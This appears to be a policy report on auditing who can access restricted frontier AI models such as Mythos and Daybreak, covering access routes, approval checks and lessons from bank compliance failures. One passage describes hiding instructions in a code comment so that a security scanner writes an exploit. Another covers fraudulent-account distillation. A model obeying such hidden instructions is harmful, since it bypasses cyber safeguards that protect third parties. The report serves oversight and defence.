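- **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** takes a few weeks and covers one system, with API access and a small amount of internal information. The auditor could compare approvals with accounts on a single date, mostly from files that the developer supplied.
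- **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** takes months at least. It adds extensive internal documents, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across several departments and some continuous monitoring. The auditor could check whether access ended on time throughout the period, and ask reviewers why they made exceptions.
- **AAL-3 (high assurance)** requires deeper access. For an access list, this might mean that the auditor extracts the records from the developer's and cloud providers' systems itself.
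- **AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The auditor might compare approvals with use all year round, on equipment that the developer cannot alter, and collect evidence from customers as well.

AAL-2 seems the right minimum for a large programme, because it would let the auditor test a whole period, as a Type II report does. METR's latest assessment at Anthropic came close to this level in length and access. It involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on site for eleven weeks, around fifteen interviews and a good deal of internal data. AAL-4 would make sense if a regulator suspected a developer of secretly giving access to a favoured customer.

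Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that are clear enough to verify or falsify. This is less of a problem for an access list, because whether an account had an approval on 3 November is a yes-or-no question. Cotra's concern about relying on opaque judgement applies more to the fourth claim, that use stayed within scope.

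### The minimum an auditor needs

An auditor needs to be able to read four of the developer's systems directly:

1. The approval system, with applications, decisions and reasons, including refusals.
2. The entitlement system, with every account that has the restricted setting and a history of who changed it.
3. The logs, with the time, account and credential for each use.
4. The billing system, because a customer who pays for a restricted model should be on the list. Someone who hid an account from the entitlement records might forget the invoice.

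An extract from these systems is a poor substitute because it contains only what somebody chose to include. In METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews. That evidence makes sense for judging an argument about risk, but it would not show an access auditor which accounts were open.

Interviews are still necessary, because records rarely show why someone broke a rule. The auditor should choose whom to interview, and should include the junior staff who process applications as well as their managers.

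The auditor should also choose the samples, after checking that the set it draws from is complete. A random sample from Anthropic's original 141,000 transcripts could never have included the fourth incident, because that incident was not among them. Similarly, a sample drawn from the access list would miss intruders, who are not on the list.

Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish its conclusions or report them to the regulator, preferably both. The public report could give the number and seriousness of the faults, with names included only in the report to the regulator. The contract should allow the auditor to take unredacted findings to the regulator without the developer's consent. It should also require a developer that dismisses its access auditor early to tell the regulator about the dismissal and whether there were disagreements beforehand. American listed companies have to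 disclose the same things when they change auditors.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have a good argument for limiting an auditor's access to protect customer confidentiality. A bank's work with Mythos may reveal flaws that the bank has not fixed, and the bank did not agree to show them to an auditor. But the auditor can test the first three claims using only approvals, accounts and times, without reading any prompts.

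Checking how customers use their access is harder. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of usage data, and Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them only aggregate results. An audit could use this method to protect customers, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer to run the search honestly. The auditor could reduce that problem by watching the search run and then choosing a small sample of full records to read on the developer's premises.

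White said information was redacted from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. These reasons are weaker for an access list, because the names of a developer's customers would not help a rival train a better model, though they could help its sales staff.

Security is a more serious concern, because every outsider with access gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July also involved a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. An access auditor can avoid much of this risk by working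 on the developer's own computers with read-only accounts and taking no copies away. Unlike an evaluator, it can also do most of its work without access to the restricted model, so someone who stole its credentials could see the access list but couldn't use the model.

A large developer should be able to afford the audit. METR's latest assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and an access audit three times as long would still cost little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture. The developer's staff would also spend time answering questions and setting up accounts for the auditor. Cost is a stronger objection for a small developer with ten approved customers, where a few weeks of work at AAL-1 may be enough.

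## List every route to the capability

A hypothetical bank has one entry on Anthropic's customer list, but there are eight ways to use a restricted model on its software. Its penetration testers have an approved account in Claude Console, where customers manage software that calls Anthropic's models. The rest of its security staff have a separate approved account on the Claude Enterprise plan. The bank also uses Claude through two Amazon cloud accounts, a Google Cloud project and another company's coding tool. Its programmers run Anthropic's code scanner, and an outside testing firm works on the bank's systems under the firm's own approval. An auditor who only confirmed that the bank had an approval would not have examined any of these routes.

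An auditor should first list every route to the capability, meaning every combination of product, account and setting through which someone can use it. A customer list records who pays, which isn't the same as who has access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users include people who come through cloud providers, authorised resellers and products built on Claude, many of whom never deal with Anthropic directly. Government testers and the company's own staff may not pay at all.

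### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two programmes for security teams. Project Glasswing gave access to Mythos, and an earlier Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger version of the second programme, with three tiers:

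| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

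All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's guide to the programme. The tiers differ in which requests those models will complete, so the model's name in a log entry is not enough to identify the tier.

In Claude Console, every administrator of the organisation counts toward the user limit, whether or not they do security work. A company with 26 administrators would exceed the Specialized limit before adding any testers. The rule makes sense if administrators can give themselves access at will. But Anthropic also says that customers in the upper two tiers may add only members of the team named in the application, and an IT administrator probably isn't on that team. An auditor should find out whether such an administrator can already use the model or would first have to change a setting.

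How access reaches individual users depends on the plan:

- In Claude Console, an administrator can assign the tier to any workspace except the default one. The workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's security requirements, so the auditor should record whether it is active as well as whether someone has switched it on.
- On Enterprise plans, the owner attaches the tier to a custom role, and everyone with that role gets access.
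- On Team plans, which are eligible only for Defense Access, everyone gets access automatically. If five people at a 40-person company do security work, the other 35 have the capability too, and so does the next person to join.

On a Team plan, access can therefore spread beyond the security staff without an intruder or a careless administrator. Anthropic designed the plan this way, so the auditor should count all 40 people as having access but not report it as a fault.

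Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Console account as separate organisations, and approval of one does not carry over to the other. The auditor should match approvals to accounts by organisation identifier. Matching by company name could make an unapproved account look approved because another part of the company had applied.

Some approved parties never applied to the new programme, Specialized Access. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into it without asking them to seek approval again for current models, and their older access continued under its existing terms. Anthropic had already extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The inventory needs to list both the old route and the new one for each member.

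### Cloud accounts and other companies' products

Customers can also use Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. An approved customer links its cloud account to its Anthropic organisation and runs a command to prove that it administers the account. Anthropic allows up to ten linked AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and a customer can add one after approval without applying again. One entry on the access list may therefore cover ten cloud accounts, each with its own users and permissions. Claude Console counts users against the limits of 75 and 25. An auditor should test whether anything counts people who use Claude through a linked cloud account.

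The default settings have also changed. Under Anthropic's instructions from early October, approved access applied automatically to every workspace in a linked account on Claude Platform on AWS, Claude Platform on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Under the newer instructions, the customer turns on the tier for linked accounts. An auditor covering the whole autumn needs to know when the default changed and whether accounts linked before then kept their access.

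Cloud customers get Mythos about five business days after approval, and those with a committed contract must also accept an offer in the cloud provider's marketplace. The marketplace record comes from a company other than Anthropic, so the auditor can use it to check the date in Anthropic's own system.

Access is narrower on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS customers use models from several developers. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which the Cyber Verification Program normally requires, so for now only organisations with an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules can use the programme there. Others must wait for the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which will store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. An auditor can check that every programme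 customer on Bedrock in early December has an exemption.

Another route is through coding tools and other third-party platforms built on Claude. The platform gives its customer an enrolment link, which the customer uses to connect a platform profile to Anthropic and apply for Defense or Red Team Access. Anthropic knows which profile it approved, but the platform controls who can sign in to that profile, so the auditor needs records from both companies.

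Security firms can also use Claude on behalf of their customers, with a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes between these arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and send the customer a finished result, such as a report.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these at the Defense tier.
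- An unconstrained product would let customers do such things as type their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

For the first two, the inventory should list both the firm and the particular service, because a firm approved for its managed service might also have built a scanner that Anthropic has never reviewed.

Anthropic has a similar product, Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and has used Mythos since August. Claude Enterprise customers can use the scanner once their administrators turn it on, but this does not give them access to Mythos elsewhere. An auditor who checked every use of Mythos against the Cyber Verification Program's approvals could mistake legitimate scans for unauthorized access. Listing the scanner as a separate route avoids this mistake.

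It still needs testing, because the customer supplies the code that Mythos reads. Someone could hide instructions in a code comment to try to make the model write an exploit instead of a repair. If that worked, the customer could steer the model and would belong on the access list.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, called Daybreak, now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work. It reduces refusals on several general models but excludes the specialised cyber models. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and exploit development. It reduces refusals on more of the general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber.

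The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses on an allowlist. The allowlist would stop a thief who tried a stolen API key at home, but not one who had already broken into the customer's network. The auditor should record Red approval and GPT-6 Cyber approval separately, because a company with the first may not have the second.

After approval, the owner of the customer's API organisation still has to enable Daybreak for a specific project, which has its own API keys. As with Anthropic's workspaces, the default project is not eligible. Access in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depends on a separate setting that the workspace owner assigns by role.

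These two settings can give the same engineer two routes to the same model. If she signs in to Codex with her ChatGPT account, her access depends on her role. If she signs in with an API key, it depends on the project, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Removing her role when she changes jobs would close the first route but leave the second open for as long as her key worked.

Some users may not realise that they have reduced safeguards. For models older than GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's API gives a request the highest available Daybreak tier unless the software specifies otherwise. Starting with Terra, a request that names no tier gets the standard safeguards. An auditor who searched the logs only for requests that asked for Daybreak would miss many requests to older models that received it by default.

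The list of approved organisations also leaves some people out. Individuals can apply only for Blue, but OpenAI says that some may have Red as an exception. Customers may not build ordinary Daybreak access into products for outsiders, and OpenAI directs companies that want to do so to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. An auditor should ask for the names of the individuals with exceptions and of the partner companies.

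Amazon Bedrock became a route to the Daybreak models on 11 August (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). A customer first enrols with OpenAI, then asks its AWS account team for access. OpenAI records the enrolment and AWS records the access, so an audit needs both companies' records. Daybreak Blue appears as a separate model on Bedrock but as a setting on an ordinary model in OpenAI's own API, so a search for one form will not find the other.

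### Why a list of models is poor evidence of access

OpenAI's API has an endpoint, `/models`, that lists the models available to an account. OpenAI tells customers not to rely on this list as the only proof of access, because some Daybreak models they can use may not appear there. If a customer sends a request directly to the older GPT-5.5-Cyber and it succeeds, the customer has access even if the list omits the model.

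A list can also suggest access that a customer lacks. GPT-6.1 Terra may appear for someone whose Daybreak setting is off, because Terra is a general model that also works with standard safeguards. An ordinary answer from Terra doesn't show whether Daybreak is on, either.

OpenAI recommends checking access by sending a request directly to the approved model. A successful request is good evidence that the route is open, at least for a specialised model such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. For a general model, the request must also be one that the standard safeguards would block, because otherwise success shows only that the model is working.

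A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The customer may have used up its budget, chosen a key from the wrong project or changed a setting less than 15 minutes earlier. An auditor who tries GPT-6 Cyber from her own office could fail because the office's network address is not on the allowlist. She should not record a route as closed until she has seen the setting that closes it.

### Biology programmes and Google's partners

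Mythos 5.2 is also available to biologists through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards and leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier. A penetration tester and a vaccine researcher may therefore both use Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards reduced. If the researcher's account also had reduced cyber safeguards without approval, an inventory that recorded only "Mythos 5.2: approved" would not show this. The auditor needs a separate column for each kind of safeguard.

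OpenAI has at least four arrangements for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations OpenAI's general models for legitimate biological work. Each customer must name someone who oversees access, and the auditor can ask that person for a list of users. GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, became available worldwide to eligible organisations in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

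Billing records can miss users under the fourth arrangement. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers working on defences against biological threats. These developers may never receive an invoice. Billing records can also miss people who use free credits in other programmes, so the auditor should ask separately for a list of sponsored accounts.

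Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program relies more on its partners, which must track their own employees' use. Google can supply the list of partners, but the auditor will probably need each partner's records to see which employees have access. The auditor should keep those records separate from Google Cloud's records of Claude customers, which belong to a different developer's programme.

### Routes without a customer

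Employees often have access to models that no customer can use. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal research model improved more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules. The criteria should specify whether an unreleased model like this counts as a restricted capability. This can matter legally because the US order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

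A cloud provider's employees may also have access to the models it hosts. Amazon said in August that AWS security teams were already using both Daybreak models on Bedrock. Those teams may have been approved like any other customer, but an auditor should also ask about the engineers who run Bedrock, who might be able to reach a model without going through the customer sign-up process.

Contractors are easy to overlook because their names may be in a supplier's staff records instead of the developer's. They matter because the group that accessed Mythos without permission got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. The auditor should get a list of suppliers whose staff can sign in to the developer's systems, then ask each one which of its people have accounts.

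Outside evaluators can also be missing from both the customer and employee lists. The six METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic are neither customers nor employees. Government testers may have fewer restrictions than any customer. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, whereas even Specialized Access prohibits some activities. An auditor should record when each test account opened and when it was due to close, because a test can end without anyone closing the account.

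Engineers also run copies of a service in test environments, where they may turn off the safeguards to find out whether a fault comes from the model or from a filter. If the test environment accepts ordinary company logins, everyone at the company could have a route to the capability. The auditor should get a list of every running copy of the model from the system that manages the servers rather than from engineers, who may have forgotten copies they set up in a hurry.

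Older versions need their own entries. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as available to approved partners, although the new Cyber Verification Program starts with 5.1. Mythos Preview is not on that list, so the auditor should check directly whether any account can still call it. OpenAI will keep GPT-5.5-Cyber in its API for existing customers until 1 February 2027. OpenAI also says some older organisation-wide access may continue while customers move to the new project settings, so a project with Daybreak switched off might still have access.

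Some exemptions predate all of these programmes. In 2025 Anthropic was already letting manually vetted users use models without the usual output filters. An auditor should find out whether Anthropic ended those exemptions or moved them into a current programme.

The last route is a copy of the model's weights. Someone with the weights and enough computing power doesn't need an account, and the developer can't switch off a copy it doesn't control. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, the auditor has to include the copies that serve Fable to the public. Anyone who stole one would have the model without the external filters that separate Fable from Mythos. The inventory should list every place where the developer or a cloud provider stores the weights, including backups, and everyone who can read or copy them.

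### Completing the inventory

The auditor can start the inventory with interviews, but no single employee is likely to know every route. The auditor should therefore also read the settings and code that determine which safeguards apply to a request. Every exception there should correspond to a route on the list. An exception labelled "temporary partner test" with no partner listed would need an explanation.

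The auditor can also check the list of routes against traffic. Suppose the servers running a restricted model handled 2,000,000 requests on one day, and the known routes account for 1,994,000. The other 6,000 came from a source missing from the list, perhaps an automatic test that nobody mentioned. The total has to come from the servers, because a total compiled from the known routes would always match. Even if the numbers match, the list could be missing a route that nobody used that day, so the auditor also needs to check the settings.

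The finished inventory should have a line for each route, with the people who can open or close it and the records that show its state. For the programmes of late 2026, it would look roughly like this:

| Route | Who controls the entitlement | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Console | Anthropic grants the tier, and the customer's administrator assigns it to a workspace | Grant, workspace status and history of members |
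| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic grants the tier, and the customer's owner assigns it to a role | Role settings and history of who had the role |
| Claude Team plan | Anthropic grants access to the whole team, and the customer decides who joins | Grant and full membership history |
| Individual Claude plan | Anthropic | Approval and account setting |
| Claude through a cloud provider | Anthropic and the customer's cloud administrator | Linked accounts, tier settings, cloud permissions and any marketplace offer |
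| Third-party platform using Claude | Anthropic approves the profile, and the platform controls sign-in | Linked profile and the platform's user records |
| Security firm's service or product | Anthropic approves each one, and the firm runs it | Approval for that service, the firm's operator list and product settings |
| Claude Security | Anthropic offers the scanner, and the customer's administrator enables it | Scanner setting and scan records |
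| Daybreak through OpenAI's API | OpenAI approves the organisation, and its owner enables a project | Project settings and keys, plus model approval and allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Daybreak in ChatGPT or Codex | The workspace owner for ChatGPT sign-in, or the API organisation's owner for API keys | Role history or project settings |
| Individual Daybreak access | OpenAI | Approval, account setting and any exception for Red |
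| Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI enrols the customer, and AWS gives access | OpenAI's enrolment record and AWS's access record |
| Biology programmes | Anthropic or OpenAI, with the customer managing its own users | Approval, safeguard settings and the customer's user list |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Google DeepMind approves the partner, and the partner chooses staff | Google's approval and the partner's staff records |
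| Older models and exemptions | The developer | Current entitlement settings and a direct test request |
| Employees and contractors | Managers and system administrators at the developer or cloud provider | Internal permissions, compared with staff and supplier records |
| Outside evaluators and government testers | The developer's staff who set up the test | Test agreement, account settings and closing date |
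| Test environments | The engineers who run them | Server inventory, safeguard settings and login permissions |
| Copies of the weights | The developer's or cloud provider's infrastructure staff | Storage inventory, permissions and copying records |

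## Check how each party was identified and approved

Once the auditor knows the routes to the capability, they check how each party was approved. Someone at the developer decided that the party was genuine and met the criteria, and the auditor has to work out whether that decision was right at the time.

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are. Their know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to stop criminals from moving money under false names or through companies that hide their owners. The checks AI developers now run on applicants resemble some parts of these rules but leave out others.

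### What a bank has to find out

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. It adopted its current recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Each country puts them into its own law.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must normally collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It then verifies these details with documents, such as a passport or articles of incorporation, or by other means, such as a public database. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it finds a substantive discrepancy, it must record how the discrepancy was resolved and keep that record for five years. An auditor would want the same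 kind of record from an AI developer, because it shows what a reviewer noticed and why she approved the party anyway.

A company's registration papers may not show who ultimately owns or controls it. American banks once had no general duty to find out, and *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, warned that this let criminals and kleptocrats use the financial system anonymously. Banks now have to identify these people, called beneficial owners. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, defines them as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person who controls it. If five people own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person in control. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* argues that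 a 25% threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed.

According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), banks no longer have to repeat the ownership check each time a company opens a new account, under an order of 13 February 2026. They must still do the check when a company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, and when their own risk procedures require it.

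A bank must also understand what the customer wants the account for, so that it can check risky customers more closely and notice when someone's behaviour doesn't fit that purpose. A travel agency that withdraws large amounts of cash abroad might have a good explanation, but the bank should ask for it.

Finally, the law requires independent testing of whether the bank does all this, but the tester can be a bank employee who doesn't work in the function being tested. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* says the tester should report directly to the board or to a committee made up mostly of outside directors. No rule sets how often the bank must test, though the manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. Government examiners can read the tester's working papers.

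These duties may change. In April FinCEN proposed rules that would, among other things, clarify what it expects of independent testing and treat faults in a programme's design separately from faults in how a bank carries it out. The accounting firm BDO reported over the summer that FinCEN had set no date for finalising the rules.

### What AI developers ask for

| Part of a bank's regime | Closest equivalent at Anthropic and OpenAI |
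|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Government photo ID, a possible selfie, and business registration for organisations |
| Identify the beneficial owners | None in Anthropic's published application requirements |
| Look harder at risky customers | More evidence for higher tiers, and joint review with the US government for Anthropic's Specialized Access |
| Keep monitoring | Data retention and automated safety checks, with power to withdraw access |
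| Test the programme independently | No legal duty |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the company Persona to check IDs, so a forgery that gets past Persona might work at both. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that applicants must hold the physical document in front of a camera, and that photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs aren't accepted. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device.

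An ID check of this kind is good evidence that a real person applied, but weaker evidence that she works for the company she named, and it doesn't cover her colleagues. When an organisation applies, Anthropic asks for information about the business and the applicant. Its instructions don't mention an ID check for each of the 75 people who may then use Red Team Access, although their employer must attest to background checks.

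The professional evidence has no close parallel in banking. An in-house red team needs proof of its employer's security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also needs certified testers, public work or a redacted test report. Established testing firms can instead show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and it would be sensible for an auditor to do the same.

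The instructions include no question about who owns the applicant. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said in February that the company did not offer commercial access to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a policy it could hardly enforce without checking ownership. Anthropic may do this check internally. The auditor should ask which database its reviewers search, what size of shareholding they look for and where they record the answer.

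Copying the banks' ownership test wouldn't fully solve the problem, because that test is meant to identify individual owners. A company owned by a foreign government may have none, and foreign governments are a large part of officials' concern here.

### Re-examining a file

For each file in the sample, the auditor should repeat the reviewer's work from the beginning:

1. **Identity.** Look up the organisation in the official business register and compare its name, number and address with the file. View the applicant's record on Persona's platform. Then telephone the organisation, using a number that didn't come from the application, and ask whether this person could apply on its behalf.
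2. **Ownership.** Trace the owners upward until reaching individuals, a government or a widely held public company. Search sanctions lists and the news for each.
3. **Evidence.** Ask the issuer about each certificate and the client about each reference. An authentic certificate may belong to someone with the same name as the applicant's tester.
4. **Decision.** Find out who approved the party, on what date, under which version of the criteria, and whether that person had the authority to do so.
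5. **Exceptions.** Look for any requirement that the reviewer waived, any document that arrived after approval, and any earlier refusal of the same applicant.

The auditor needs to know what was true on the day of the decision as well as what is true now. If a Chinese investor bought a firm in November, the reviewer who approved the firm in October didn't make a mistake.

Redoing the ownership search has become harder in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN, which will delete the data it already holds on Americans. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The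 public could never search FinCEN's database, but a government auditor might have used it. For a private American firm, the auditor will probably have to ask for the share register and compare it with tax or bank documents.

In this invented example of the procedure, Larkfield Security applied for Red Team Access as a small testing firm on 12 October 2026, and a reviewer approved it on 23 October. The file contains a registration number, a link to the firm's website, certificates for two testers and a client reference from September.

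The company was registered in March 2025, according to the business register, so it meets the requirement that a registration be at least a year old. But it was a web design business until August 2026, when someone bought it and renamed it. There can be innocent reasons for this, and the criteria don't forbid it, but it defeats the purpose of the one-year rule.

The new owner is a holding company in a foreign country that doesn't publish shareholders' names. The auditor can't find out who owns the company. The reviewer couldn't have either, but didn't try. The auditor confirms the client reference by calling the client's switchboard and reaching the head of IT, who says Larkfield did the work.

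The main problem is with the certificates. The issuer's directory confirms the first, but for the second the file has only a screenshot with the reviewer's note "link broken, looks OK". The issuer confirms that the second certificate is real, but its holder tells the auditor that she left Larkfield on 30 September, and the firm's payroll records show the same date. Larkfield therefore had only one certified tester when it applied, and the criteria require two.

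The auditor could write the finding like this:

Larkfield Security did not meet the requirement for two certified testers when the developer approved it on 23 October 2026, because its second tester had left on 30 September. The reviewer accepted a screenshot of her certificate without contacting her or the issuer, and recorded no exception. The developer also does not know who owns Larkfield, and its criteria did not require it to find out.

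Larkfield may have reused an old list of staff, so the auditor doesn't accuse the firm of lying. The auditor also records the reviewer's mistake separately from a weakness in the criteria. Even if the link had worked, a careful reviewer would have found a valid certificate in the directory and could still have approved Larkfield. The developer could fix that weakness by asking each tester to confirm from a company email address that she works there.

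The auditor should next read the same reviewer's other approvals. If a third of them rely on screenshots, Larkfield is one example of a wider problem. Workload might explain some of it. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but says they are currently taking longer because of high demand. A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to overlook a broken link.

### Fraudulent accounts and hidden connections

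An auditor who reads files one at a time can miss that the same person is behind several applicants. In a February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

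That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. The companies got in through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic connected the accounts through clues such as shared payment methods, network addresses and synchronised timing.

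Anthropic listed security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said it had strengthened verification there. These routes mostly led to ordinary models rather than a restricted one, and a programme that requires a physical ID and a business registration should be harder to flood with fraudulent applications. Even so, an auditor should compare different parties' files, looking for shared payment cards, addresses, telephone numbers, directors and referees. Two small firms that give each other as client references deserve a closer look.

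The South Korean carrier SK Telecom worried US officials in June because of its parent company, SK Group, though nobody seems to have doubted SK Telecom's own identity. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, relaying a report in WIRED, says that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, but SK Group's other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

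An ordinary ownership search goes up from a company to its owners. It would have found SK Group, but a reviewer would also have had to check the sister companies to find the Chinese interests. One of these sister companies, the chip maker SK hynix, received Mythos access in the same expansion. A rule that excluded the carrier because of the group's business in China would seem to exclude SK hynix too, so the developer needs to write down how close a corporate connection must be to count.

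SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it has no ties to China. Tom's Hardware reports, however, that the company listed a stake of roughly $17 million in a joint venture with China Unicom in a 2025 US securities filing. A stake that small may well be harmless, but a reviewer should check such a denial against the filing rather than just record it.

The government seems to have found the connection only after the fact. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report, sourced to two anonymous White House officials, that Anthropic submitted 111 organisations for government approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling anyone. Officials reportedly came across the carrier while checking the additions. If this is right, the auditor should check parties added in a batch after the main review especially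 carefully.

### What TD Bank's testers missed

A legal duty to conduct independent testing doesn't guarantee good tests. In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, $1.3 billion. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, this was FinCEN's largest penalty ever against a depository institution. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

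FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that when internal auditors tested how the bank assessed its money-laundering risks, they "simply determined whether controls existed", without checking whether staff used them properly. Several of the failures in the order would have been visible to anyone who opened the right file:

- TD opened accounts in 2019 for a religious institution whose leader had publicly reported ties to terrorist organisations. The only news search on record for this customer dates from May 2024.
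- A Florida customer said it made computers. Product reviews on its own website indicated that it sold prescription drugs, and its address was a home that several other customers also used.
- A money launderer identified an absent account holder by showing staff a photo of the person's ID on his phone. Anthropic's rule against photos of documents addresses this trick, provided that Persona enforces it.
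- A branch employee took bribes and opened more than 2,000 accounts, many of them for shell companies with nominee owners (people who lend their names to hide the real ones).

The last case is a reason to count approvals by reviewer. A corrupt reviewer knows what an auditor wants to see, so his files may look perfect. But he may have approved far more applicants than his colleagues, or handled applications that the system should have sent to someone else.

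TD also had a backlog of 1.6 million customers whose risk it had never scored. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, and a committee of executives recommended against a special effort to clear the backlog. Even a careful test of the bank's scores would have missed these customers.

A 2020 internal audit rated the bank's anti-money-laundering work high-risk, largely because reviews and changes to its monitoring rules were overdue. A senior manager agreed that new rules were necessary but cited the budget. An access auditor should check whether anyone acted on old findings.

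### The cost of stricter checks

Stricter checks also turn away people who should have access. Suppose 1,000 parties apply to a programme and 10 are impostors. If the reviewers catch 90% of the impostors and wrongly refuse 3% of the honest applicants, they refuse 9 impostors and about 30 honest applicants. More than three-quarters of the refusals are mistakes, even though the reviewers are quite accurate. An auditor who reads only approved files will miss these mistakes, so the sample should include refusals.

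Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. This helps an honest firm that sent the wrong document, but also helps an impostor learn what to forge, so the developer should keep an applicant's earlier applications together to let a reviewer see what changed. An undercover application could test whether reviewers notice the changes.

Small and new firms have the most trouble with these checks. For example, four experienced testers who leave a large company to start their own in June can't show a year-old registration in October. Each could apply for Defense Access as an individual, but that access doesn't cover penetration tests for clients. The developer could accept other evidence from them, such as a direct reference from a previous employer, if someone senior approves the exception in writing.

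Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Specialized Access requires a review with the US government, and applicants have to describe work on critical systems that they can't do at the lower tier. A European grid operator may not want American officials to read that description. Semafor reported in June that European officials were already frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Some applicants will also lack acceptable ID, because Anthropic refuses digital IDs and accepts physical ones only from "most countries".

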